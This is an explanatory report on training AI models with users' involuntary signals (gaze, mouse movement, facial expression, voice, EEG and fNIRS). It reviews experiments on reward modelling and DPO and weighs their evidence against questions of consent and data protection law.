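# Training AI on Users' Involuntary Physiological and Neural Signals: Evidence, Law and Consent

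## How an AI model could learn from reactions people do not choose

When people use an AI system, their eyes rest on one sentence and skip the next, their faces and voices change, their hearts speed up or slow down, and their brains respond within about half a second to something that looks like a mistake. They choose few of these reactions. Developers already train AI models on judgments that people give deliberately, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Researchers have begun to train models on bodily reactions too, by converting them into a reward, which is a number that training pushes a model to increase. Should anyone be allowed to use these reactions as rewards, and who must agree first?

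One reason to train AI on involuntary reactions is that users rarely rate a chatbot's answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Search engines and recommendation systems dealt with a similar shortage years ago by learning from clicks, but a chatbot's answer gives its reader little to click on. Clicks are a form of implicit feedback, which is information about a person's preferences that a system infers from behaviour or bodily reactions. People choose to click, but implicit feedback can also come from involuntary signals, which are bodily or neural reactions that a person does not choose to give and cannot reliably withhold.

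A more ambitious reason to train AI on brain recordings comes from Donoso (2026), who argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that text and speech express only a filtered part of brain activity, so recordings could hold information about how people judge and reason that their words leave out. He proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" as one way to use this information. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso acknowledges that the approach "remains largely unexplored" for high-level thinking.

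### The signals, and how far people control them

| Signal | Sensor | What the sensor records |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Eye tracker or ordinary webcam | Where the eyes rest (fixations) and when they jump (saccades) |
| Pupil size | Eye tracker | Pupil diameter, roughly 2 to 8 millimetres |
| Facial expression | Camera | Movements of the facial muscles |
| Tone of voice | Microphone | Pitch, loudness and rhythm, apart from the words |
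| Heart rate | Electrodes on the chest, or an optical sensor in a watch | The time between beats |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the fingers or palm | Small changes in sweating |
| Electrical brain activity | Electroencephalography (EEG): electrodes on the scalp | Voltage changes, millisecond by millisecond |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS): light sources and detectors on the head | Changes near the brain's surface, over seconds |

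Gaze is the easiest of these signals to control. Anyone can look away from a screen, but people make about three eye movements every second and hardly anyone decides on each one. Mouse movements, which Chang and colleagues recorded alongside gaze, are even more deliberate. A reader moves the mouse on purpose to scroll, but does not choose to tell the system anything by doing so.

The pupil is harder to control. It shrinks in bright light and widens with arousal or mental effort, responses that *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes as partly reflexive and partly voluntary. For example, attending to a bright spot without moving the eyes shrinks the pupil slightly. Training can increase this control. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation* (Imhof, Raschle and colleagues, 2026), 23 healthy people trained over three sessions to change their pupil size with mental strategies while watching a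 live measurement of it. They became significantly better at shrinking their pupils but not at enlarging them. When they later listened to sounds, their pupils widened more in response if they were regulating them in either direction than if they were not, possibly because regulating takes effort. Three days of coaching in a room with controlled lighting is also very different from hiding a reaction during an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

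Researchers disagree about how far facial expressions are involuntary. *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles* gives the often-repeated account that most people can move the mouth at will, but only about 20% can deliberately move the muscles around the eyes. *The portrait of Dorian Gray* attributes the difference to two anatomically separate pathways, one for posed expressions and one for spontaneous ones. The split may be less clear, since *Expression Authenticity* cites laboratory and naturalistic studies that found no strong support for any muscle as a reliable marker of real feeling. People can also suppress an expression. *From seeing to showing*, a research review by Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), reports that suppression makes the face show less, leaves the feeling much as it was and raises physiological arousal. A heart or skin sensor may therefore detect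 more when someone keeps a straight face for the camera.

As with the face, a speaker can put on a cheerful tone of voice, but few people monitor their pitch through a whole conversation. People can control their heart rate and skin conductance only indirectly, for example by breathing slowly or thinking calming thoughts. In the study by Imhof and colleagues, participants' heart rates slowed during the sounds when they were shrinking their pupils.

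Brain activity comes closest to the plain meaning of "involuntary". An error-related potential is a brief EEG pattern that appears when a person perceives a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) calls such patterns "automatically and involuntarily generated". In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar response between 200 and 650 milliseconds after an event, too early for anyone to have composed a reply. They use the term passive brain-computer interface for a system that infers a person's state from brain activity without any intentional action by that person.

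People keep some control even here, because the brain has to notice an event before it can respond to it. A person who stops paying attention reveals little, but is then no longer using the system. Other brain signals are easier to control. To calibrate a measure of mental workload, Mihić Zidar and colleagues had participants alternate between subtraction problems and a pleasant memory, so the participants changed the reading by choosing what to think about. The same method should work on fNIRS, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Because blood flow lags brain activity by seconds, fNIRS is better suited to measuring sustained effort than a reaction to one mistake.

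### Training on stated preferences

The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

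To collect a preference, the developer has the language model write two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r, for each response. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

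Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole collection. A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so wrongly ordered pairs affect the adjustments more.

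In the optimisation step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for differing from the original model, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to its training data.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the original model.

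Preference training is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, that process also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and preference training mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Bodily reactions would also be useful for these qualities, because a program can't test whether a reply was tactful the way it can test whether code runs.

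### Where a bodily signal can enter

The preference formula needs a pair of responses and a verdict on which one won, and that verdict can come from a reaction instead of a deliberate choice. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Kiegeland and colleagues that used eye-tracking signals to build preference pairs for DPO. In robotics, where there may be no pair to compare, the reaction can serve as the reward itself. Kim trained a simulated robot arm on a reward of 1 − p, where p is the probability, estimated from EEG, that an observer has just perceived an error. A p of 0.8, for example, gives a reward of 0.2. Kim combined this with ordinary rewards for doing the task. The brain signals came from a public dataset that other researchers had recorded from 12 people watching a robot.

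A reward model can also take reactions as an extra input while still using deliberate choices as labels. Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two chatbot responses they preferred, and fitted a reward model that predicts their preferences from traces such as how long each worker looked at a response and how far down they read. They then used the model's predictions as the preference pairs for DPO. The reward model cannot score a response unless someone has read it while being observed, so each new round of training requires new recordings and further intrudes on readers' privacy.

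The third route avoids that by training a model to predict the reactions. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) analysed EEG from 20 people driving in a simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would trigger a strong brain response. They then subtracted that prediction from the reward of a self-driving program, so nobody needed to wear electrodes once the network was trained.

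Text systems can combine a predictor with the extra-input design. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues use existing models to estimate how long a reader would spend on each word, then feed this synthetic gaze data to their reward model. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines this by spreading the estimated reading time over neighbouring words, since readers also take in text on either side of the word they are looking at.

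Once a network can predict people's reactions, the consent at stake is mainly that of the people whose signals trained it. The drivers in Zhuang's study gave their signals once, with written consent and for pay. The network can keep estimating their reactions indefinitely, so a passenger in a car trained on those estimates would give no signal.

### Identification, live adaptation and training

One recording can serve three purposes that the law and public debate often fail to distinguish. A tutoring program with webcam access could use it for identification, matching a student's face to an account without assessing what the student feels. The program could also use it for live adaptation, offering a simpler explanation when it detects a frown. Or its developer could store the frown as evidence that the explanation was bad and use it to train the next version.

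*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses only live adaptation. It is meant for people whose illness or disability limits their speech or movement. The user looks at a computer-generated image while a decoder estimates from EEG the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is below 0.5, a second model rewrites the prompt and the generator makes a new image. This repeats until the probability reaches 0.5 or the system reaches a set number of attempts. The image generator's weights never change, so one user's dissatisfaction does not affect what the next user sees.

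Training changes a model's weights, and that change outlasts the session and affects people who never used the sensor. A product can easily both respond to signals live and train on them. Someone has to train the decoder behind a live system, as Zhang and colleagues did with recordings from ten participants, and a company that stores the signals from live use can train on them later.

Three legal terms are relevant to all three purposes. Special-category data are types of personal data, including health data, that Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing unless an exception applies. A private right to sue lets the people affected take a company to court without waiting for a regulator to act. Opt-in consent is permission that a person must give before anyone collects or uses the data, unlike a right to object afterwards.

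Opt-in consent fits explicit feedback well because users can decide whether to rate each answer. Someone who agrees to wear an EEG headset decides once, and can then withhold a reaction to a particular answer only by ceasing to pay attention or taking the headset off.

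## Experiments that use gaze, face and voice as feedback

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training chatbots on users' reactions works. They built a dataset called IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), which covers 1,336 tasks by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

### Mouse and gaze traces from ordinary computers

Each worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 of the tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. In the other 641, the worker judged one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of which character the worker was looking at, but it stored no video.

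The researchers fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to these traces as their reward model. It correctly predicted 64.2% of the workers' choices between two answers. A language model trained on the text alone predicted 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the pairs with no training on this data, predicted 53.0%. The text was a poor guide because all the answers came from capable chatbots and rarely contained mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice.

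To test whether better predictions lead to better chatbots, Chang and colleagues used the predictions as preference pairs for DPO on eight small language models with roughly one to four billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each model's answers to 300 questions before and after DPO and scored them from 1 to 10.

| What the reward model used | Correct predictions | Average gain in score after DPO |
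|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| No reward model (the workers' own choices) | n/a | 0.11 |

The study's headline result is that implicit feedback raises the gain from 0.12 to 0.35, but the version that reached 0.35 left gaze out. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse-only version's lead is probably real, while the differences among the other four rows are too small to mean much. Gaze was slightly more useful for prediction, where removing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for removing the mouse data, though each accuracy figure is uncertain by about a point.

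Scrolling explains much of this pattern. People have to move the mouse to read all of a long answer, so the mouse roughly follows their eyes. With a short answer the mouse can sit anywhere, and the random forest relied more on gaze. The mouse-only version therefore improved long answers most, by 0.43 points compared with 0.22 for short ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with both signals learned from noise in the gaze data, which made its long answers worse.

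The result weakens the case for asking users to turn on a camera. A developer who wants webcam access should be able to say what it adds, and European data protection law makes this a formal test of necessity. In this experiment, the webcam added about a point and a half of prediction accuracy and did not improve the finished chatbots. Mouse tracking contributed more to prediction accuracy, and it records nothing about a person's face. Better equipment might change that ranking, since the website accepted anyone whose webcam calibration reached 70% accuracy, but it would also intrude more.

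Users can't see when a website is tracking their mouse. A browser asks permission before it switches on a webcam, but any website can log mouse movements without asking. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

The last row of the table is the strangest. Training on the workers' own choices produced a gain of only 0.11, while training on mouse-based guesses about those choices produced three times as much, even though more than a third of the guesses were wrong, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues point out that a reward model's predictions come with confidence levels, and their version of DPO gave confident predictions more weight. The workers' choices had no such weights. A fairer comparison would have asked the workers how strongly they preferred each answer and used that as the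 weight. If asking this extra question worked as well as tracking people, the only reason to track them would be that users seldom answer questions.

Chang and colleagues also had paid workers check answers to 30 questions from one of the eight models. The workers looked up facts online before scoring the answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1-mini that training on implicit feedback had helped, by 0.38 points overall, although they found the new answers slightly less informative. The check covered the version that used both mouse and gaze, so no human judges have confirmed the larger gain from the mouse alone.

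It is also unclear how well these results would carry over to ordinary users. The workers had agreed to be recorded, were paid, and had to judge each answer before continuing, so they had a reason to read it. Someone skimming a chatbot's reply at work may linger on a paragraph because it is confusing or because the phone rang. The sample was narrow too. 27 workers did 80% of the tasks, and the researchers removed 24 others after checking the quality of their recordings and written summaries. The data include no one who would refuse to let a website track their eyes.

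### Gaze that a model predicts from the text

A chatbot company could estimate where a typical reader would look instead of watching its users. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did this in 2024 with GazeReward, which uses a model trained on eye-tracking recordings to predict the reading time for each word. A small network converts these times into the numerical format that the reward model uses for words. The system then either places the results before the text or adds them to the corresponding words, and the reward model trains on people's recorded preferences in the usual way.

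Lee and colleagues later built on GazeReward by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share that word j passes to word i is proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how quickly the share shrinks with distance. The formula uses one σ for words to the left and another for words to the right, and training adjusts both. The shares from each word add up to one, so the total reading time stays the same.

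Both teams measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. These are their results with Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta:

| Study | Preference dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | OpenAssistant | 65.5% (text only) | 71.5% (predicted gaze added) |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | 53.3% (text only) | 62.4% (predicted gaze added) |
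| Lee and colleagues | OpenAssistant | 69.2% (gaze word by word) | 74.8% (gaze spread over neighbours) |
| Lee and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | 59.5% (gaze word by word) | 62.6% (gaze spread over neighbours) |
| Lee and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 65.7% (gaze word by word) | 74.2% (gaze spread over neighbours) |

The 2024 figures are the best of six settings, but the other five also beat the text-only model on both datasets. The figures from Lee and colleagues are averages over six training runs. The two sets of gains cannot be added together, because the later experiment had no text-only model for comparison. It compared two ways of representing predicted gaze, so it gives no new evidence on whether gaze helps.

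Predicted gaze is also a very different kind of evidence from the recordings in IFLLM. It depends only on the text, so it carries no information about an individual reader, such as whether they loved the answer or gave up in disgust. At most it adds general information about which words hold people's attention, which might help a reward model that has only a few thousand preference pairs to learn from.

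Some results suggest that even this overstates the human contribution. English readers see much further to the right of the word they are looking at than to the left. When Lee and colleagues fixed the spread at a human-like ratio of one to four, accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 74.8% for a spread learned in training and 74.2% for one that was equal on both sides. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread leaned to the left, the opposite of the human pattern. Much of the improvement may therefore come from smoothing out erratic numbers.

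Neither team trained a chatbot with its reward model. This matters because the most accurate reward model in IFLLM did not produce the best chatbots. Lee and colleagues do cite 2025 work by Galliamov and colleagues, which found that gaze-informed reward models could make chatbot training more efficient without making the results worse.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues conclude that their research raises "no privacy concerns" because their gaze data is synthetic. That is mostly right for the person chatting, but, as with the drivers' brain signals, the question of consent then concerns the people whose recordings trained the predictor. Both teams used the same predictor, which was trained on four collections of reading data (Dundee, GECO, ZuCo 1 and ZuCo 2). GECO dates from 2017 and ZuCo 1 from 2018, years before ChatGPT, so those readers can hardly have expected their eye movements to help score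 a chatbot's answers.

Most people would probably not mind their recordings being used this way, since the predictor produces typical reading times, which reveal almost nothing about any one reader. But a reader who did mind could do little about it. Deleting one person's recordings from ZuCo would not change a predictor that had already learned from them, or the reward models that other researchers had since trained on its output. Reward models could be trained in the same way from recordings of people's frowns or brain responses, and more people would object to that.

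This kind of training can also affect the current user, even with no camera on. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that their predictors learned from small datasets of English text and reflect any biases in that data. A chatbot trained this way would favour text that suits the reading habits of a small group of volunteers, regardless of who was using it.

### Faces and voices

Research on learning from faces is older, and the earliest work relied on deliberate expressions. In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a single trained user taught a program to choose the right grip for an object, a problem taken from the control of artificial arms. The user could press a button to penalise a bad choice. One version of the program received the grip and object as input, while the other received only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth and learned which expressions tended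 to come before a penalty.

When every round used a new object, the first version needed an average of 623.6 button presses over 15 rounds. The face-watching version, which had learned to keep changing grips until the user looked pleased, needed 137.4. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the first version could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. The researchers also asked the user to be as expressive as possible, so the facial expressions were deliberate signals, like the button presses, and count as explicit feedback as this report uses the term.

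*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) came closer to using spontaneous reactions. The researchers worked with Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot with seven people, those who looked contented or amused tended to rate a sketch highly, and those who looked sad or frowned in concentration tended to rate it poorly. The researchers then used webcams to record 28 people's faces as they looked at 334 sketches. Sketch RNN draws each sketch from a code, so they trained one network to predict people's reactions from that code and a second to adjust the code towards a better predicted reaction.

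In a blind test, 79 people preferred the sketches from the model trained on facial expressions 2,843 times and the original model's sketches 1,770 times. The new sketches of cats had larger, smiling faces and whiskers. This is the clearest case in which people's facial expressions improved a model's output, and the training used only 63 to 69 recorded reactions for each type of drawing.

The same study also shows how easily a smile can mislead. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at seeing themselves on the webcam, and one participant beamed at a drawing no better than a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so a reaction to the fiftieth sketch did not mean the same as a reaction to the first. This drift would be a much larger problem for a chatbot that someone uses every day for a year, and none of these experiments ran long enough to measure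 it.

People change their facial expressions when they are told that a machine is learning from them. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tested this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 taught a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys for good and bad moves. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also help train the program, but only the key presses did. A camera recorded everyone, and all had signed consent forms or had a parent's consent.

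The researchers then trained a network to predict from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the good key or the bad one. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Condition | Visitors not told about expressions | Visitors told |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 66% | 70% |
| Competing with family or friends on a leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Visitors who knew about the facial feedback exaggerated their expressions, which made them easier to read, but the network's guesses still worked poorly as feedback. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded games and replaced the key presses with guesses from the video. In three of the four conditions, the program learned only slightly better than it did from random feedback. It did clearly better only with visitors who were competing and also knew about the facial feedback, reaching a score of about 10, where perfect guesses would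 have given about 20.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) told participants that their reactions "are being recorded for research purposes" but gave no further detail about how they would use them, so that the reactions would stay natural. Participants had consented to the recording and received a full explanation afterwards. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned six points for picking up a passenger and lost one for hitting a roadblock or five for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. A neural network then learned to link their facial movements and nods to the points the taxi had just won or lost.

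In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi started with no information about which objects were good and had to infer this from the viewer's face. It earned more than a randomly moving taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. The network also transferred to a robot sorting rubbish, where its ranking of eight attempts broadly matched the true one. These successes were on easy problems. Three kinds of object have only six possible rankings, and the viewers sat alone in a room with nothing else to react to. Even people found these faces hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to infer the ranking from the recordings, only one did significantly better than chance.

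The two 2020 studies point to a problem with consent, because giving people the information they need for a meaningful choice also changes the signal. In the museum, this information made people's expressions more informative, but partly by turning them into deliberate messages. Cui and colleagues worry that people who know a robot is learning from them might fake their reactions to manipulate it. A company that wanted natural reactions would therefore have a motive to tell users as little as possible. Cui and colleagues also warn that others could use their method without consent, for example to record people's reactions to political messages and make the messages more persuasive.

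Few newer experiments train a model on its users' own expressions. *Facial-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to name the emotion in a picture of a face and the muscle movements behind it. The reward depends on whether the model's labels are correct, not on anyone's reaction to the model. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) tests tutoring chatbots that receive either a description of a student's expression or a well-chosen video frame. The chatbots' replies became more responsive to the expressions, but the students were simulated using faces from existing videos, and the chatbots were not retrained. The direct evidence that training on facial reactions works therefore comes mainly from experiments with sketches and simple games, and no comparable result exists for a modern chatbot.

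There is even less research on tone of voice. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) reviews earlier attempts to teach robots and programs by speaking to them, and finds that most used only the words and ignored prosody (tone of voice). One exception used the energy of a teacher's voice, measured in 25-millisecond snippets, to improve how a robot waved. In that experiment too, the teacher was speaking in order to give feedback. These experiments did not test involuntary signals such as a sigh at a chatbot's answer.

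### Adapting to a face without training on it

The most developed recent system that responds to users' faces adapts its answers live but does not learn from users' reactions. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a chatbot that watches its user through a webcam and can change its style partway through an answer. It estimates from the user's expression how engaged, confused, frustrated or bored they are. If the evidence persists, it switches to one of five styles: an analogy, a concrete example, a sympathetic tone, a summary or simpler words. Each style is a small set of extra weights that the system loads between sentences. The researchers prepared these weights beforehand from computer-generated text rather than from participants' reactions.

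Twenty people, mostly students, used Aura and two chatbots that could not see them, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 model on which Aura runs, to learn to tell apart concepts that people often confuse. They spent an average of 73 seconds in conversation with Aura before they felt ready for a quiz, compared with 93 seconds with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama 3. Their quiz scores averaged around 90% with all three. Participants felt they had learned more with Aura than with Llama 3, but a test across all three systems found no significant difference.

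It is unclear whether the camera produced this result. The researchers had specifically trained Aura to summarise and simplify, and that alone might save time. Schuchert and Holz argue that removing any part of the system would leave only the ordinary chatbot. But they could have kept every part and switched styles at random to test whether reading the user's face made any difference.

Eleven of the 20 participants ranked Aura first, five chose Llama 3 and four chose GPT-4o. They described Aura as "concise and effective" and as producing the least overload, though one found its analogies "weird". Schuchert and Holz suggest that unrequested help can feel strange because it bypasses the user's choice.

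All participants had given written consent and knew about the camera, and the software processed their faces on the spot without storing any video. When the researchers asked directly, no participant reported noticing a change of style partway through an answer. Schuchert and Holz take this as a sign that the transitions were smooth. It also means that participants could not tell when the camera was affecting what they read, so they had no particular moment at which to object.

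## Experiments that use brain signals as feedback

The brain's response to a mistake, called the error-related potential, is harder to fake than a smile. Several research groups have used it to train robots and simple navigation programs. In the earliest example Donoso cites, from 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used EEG signals to guide reinforcement learning in robotics.

### From a perceived mistake to a reward

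Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, report the same robot-arm experiment as Kim's thesis. Their method turns a brain response into a reward in four steps:

1. A person watches a robot do something right or wrong.
2. Software cuts out a two-second stretch of EEG timed to the robot's action. With 32 channels and 256 samples per second, that makes about 16,000 numbers.
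3. A small neural network turns these numbers into p, the probability that the person perceived an error.
4. The training program multiplies the resulting reward, 1 − p, by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward for doing the task.

The researchers trained the network on recordings labeled by whether the robot had made an error. It therefore learned to detect staged mistakes, which may differ from what a person would dislike. For each of the 12 people in the dataset, the researchers used a network trained only on recordings from the other 11. Most of these networks were right 70% to 90% of the time, though a few did barely better than chance.

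The simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting the objects around it. It almost never succeeded with a basic reward that covered only success and collisions. With the EEG reward added, it succeeded in 39% of attempts during the last third of training. A hand-designed reward that instead added points for staying close to an ideal path produced 54%, but somebody has to work out that path beforehand. The researchers call the two results comparable. Success varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

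A bigger problem is that the 12 people never saw this arm. The researchers replayed old recordings of them watching a real robot, and didn't explain how, or whether, they matched a recording to each new movement. If a program judged the movement and then picked a recording of the corresponding brain response, the judgment came from the program and the EEG added only realistic noise. If the recordings weren't matched to the movements, the reward contained no information about the arm, and something else must explain the improvement. At most, the experiment shows that a learning program can tolerate a decoder with these error rates, not that anyone's live reactions taught the arm to move better.

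*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up using the same recordings, has the same limitation. It tested how much weight to give the brain signal. It changed the formula to 0.5 − p, so the signal adds nothing when p is 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, the arm loses 0.09 points when p is 0.8 and gains 0.09 when p is 0.2.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
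|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight on the brain signal seemed to help, but the arm did worse with the heaviest weight than with no brain signal. The researchers suspect that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which would fit its low number of collisions. They also conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviations are around 40 percentage points for success and, relative to the averages, even larger for collisions, so the order of the rows is unreliable.

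In the experiment with the red can, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The formulas and tasks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer would have to find the right weight for each task by trial and error. With live users, that could mean recording their brain activity again for each weight tested.

### Judging performance from blood flow

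EEG picks up interference when people move. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) instead tried fNIRS, which tolerates movement better. Their 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, wore a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain. The participants watched or controlled a program in three tasks: placing a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between flags, and flying a bird through gaps between pipes in the game Flappy Bird. When participants only watched, the program started each attempt by playing well and sometimes switched to playing badly.

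The researchers trained classifiers to infer from the fNIRS signal how well the program or participant was playing. They scored the classifiers with F1, which balances false alarms against misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The ranges below cover the six combinations of task and role.

| Whose recordings trained the classifier | Good or bad play (chance: 0.50) | Good, poor or worst play (chance: 0.33) |
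|---|---|---|
| The same person's | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Those of a group that included the person | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Only other people's | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Other people's, plus a fifth of the person's own | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

The classifiers were close to useless on people whose data they had not been trained on. With some of the new person's data added, the average score for distinguishing good play from bad rose from 0.49 to 0.55, which is still a poor basis for a reward. A product built on fNIRS would therefore need calibrating for each user. Calibration would be inconvenient but would also create an obvious moment to ask for consent.

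Even the scores within one person may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of roughly five to seven seconds that started every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If one window went into the training data and its neighbour into the test data, a classifier could score well by matching the shared data instead of detecting the person's reaction. It is also suspicious that models estimating how far the play was from ideal explained about 80% of the variation for people in their training data but, in one condition, only 1% for new people.

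Santaniello and colleagues did not use the signals to train a program. That would be difficult because changes in blood flow lag five to seven seconds behind brain activity, and by then the bird may have reached another pipe. Participants also described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring", which the researchers think may have weakened the signal.

The study's researchers left two participants out of the analysis because of technical difficulties or because they did not consent to the release of their neural data. People could therefore take part in the experiment and still refuse to have their recordings published for others to train on.

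### Language and image models

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, ran what they believe is the first test of EEG as a replacement for human ratings in training a language model. They used recordings from ZuCo, one of the reading collections behind the gaze predictors described earlier. Twelve people had read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Harada and Oseki paired the sentences, treated the positive one in each pair as preferred, and trained a decoder based on Llama 3 8B to pick it.

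| What the decoder received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

Next, they used the decoder's choices as preference pairs to train GPT-2-large, an old, small language model, with DPO. GPT-4o rated the trained model's film reviews as more positive than the original model's, and about as positive as those from models trained on human ratings or on the text-only decoder's choices. The EEG therefore improved the decoder by 3.6 points but made little difference to the finished model.

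The readers were also identifying the tone of a sentence, not choosing which sentence they liked better, so their brain responses weren't preferences in the ordinary sense. The trained model learned to be positive about everything. Given the opening of a review in which the reviewer asks whether a 77-minute film is really needed, it generated "Absolutely!" and then praise for the film's subject. Harada and Oseki also divided the data by sentence instead of by reader, so it is unclear whether the decoder would work on a new person.

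*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, comes closer to the way developers collect preferences. It contains EEG recordings of 21 people comparing pairs of answers from AI models that work with both images and text. The EEG contained some information about which answer people preferred. Adding real EEG to existing reward models consistently gave better results than adding random noise, but no better than using the reward models alone.

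Doing better with EEG than with noise is weak evidence that EEG helps, because useless inputs give a model more chances to learn coincidences and can make it worse, as noise did in Harada and Oseki's experiment. A developer needs to know whether EEG improves on what a reward model can work out without it, and in this experiment it did not. The participants were also making deliberate judgments, so the researchers had their answers without decoding them from EEG.

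Zhang and colleagues, whose image generator adapts live without changing its weights, had a more accurate decoder. It was correct 80.7% of the time about whether participants were satisfied with an image. Much of this accuracy came from a large model pretrained on other EEG recordings, since a small network trained from scratch was correct only 70.2% of the time.

Two choices made decoding easier than it would be in ordinary use. Participants rated every image twice, and the researchers discarded images that received inconsistent ratings, which removed cases where people were unsure. The researchers also set the EEG window to end 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a button to give their rating. The system's intended users may be unable to press a button, and all ten participants were healthy.

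Between the first image and the last, after as many as five rounds of revision, the share that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model. But in each round, a second AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, which could improve the result without EEG. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the system made the same number of revisions without using EEG.

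They argue that the steady improvement from round to round shows that EEG guided the process. However, the EEG only determined whether the system stopped or tried again, and gave the second model no information about what to change.

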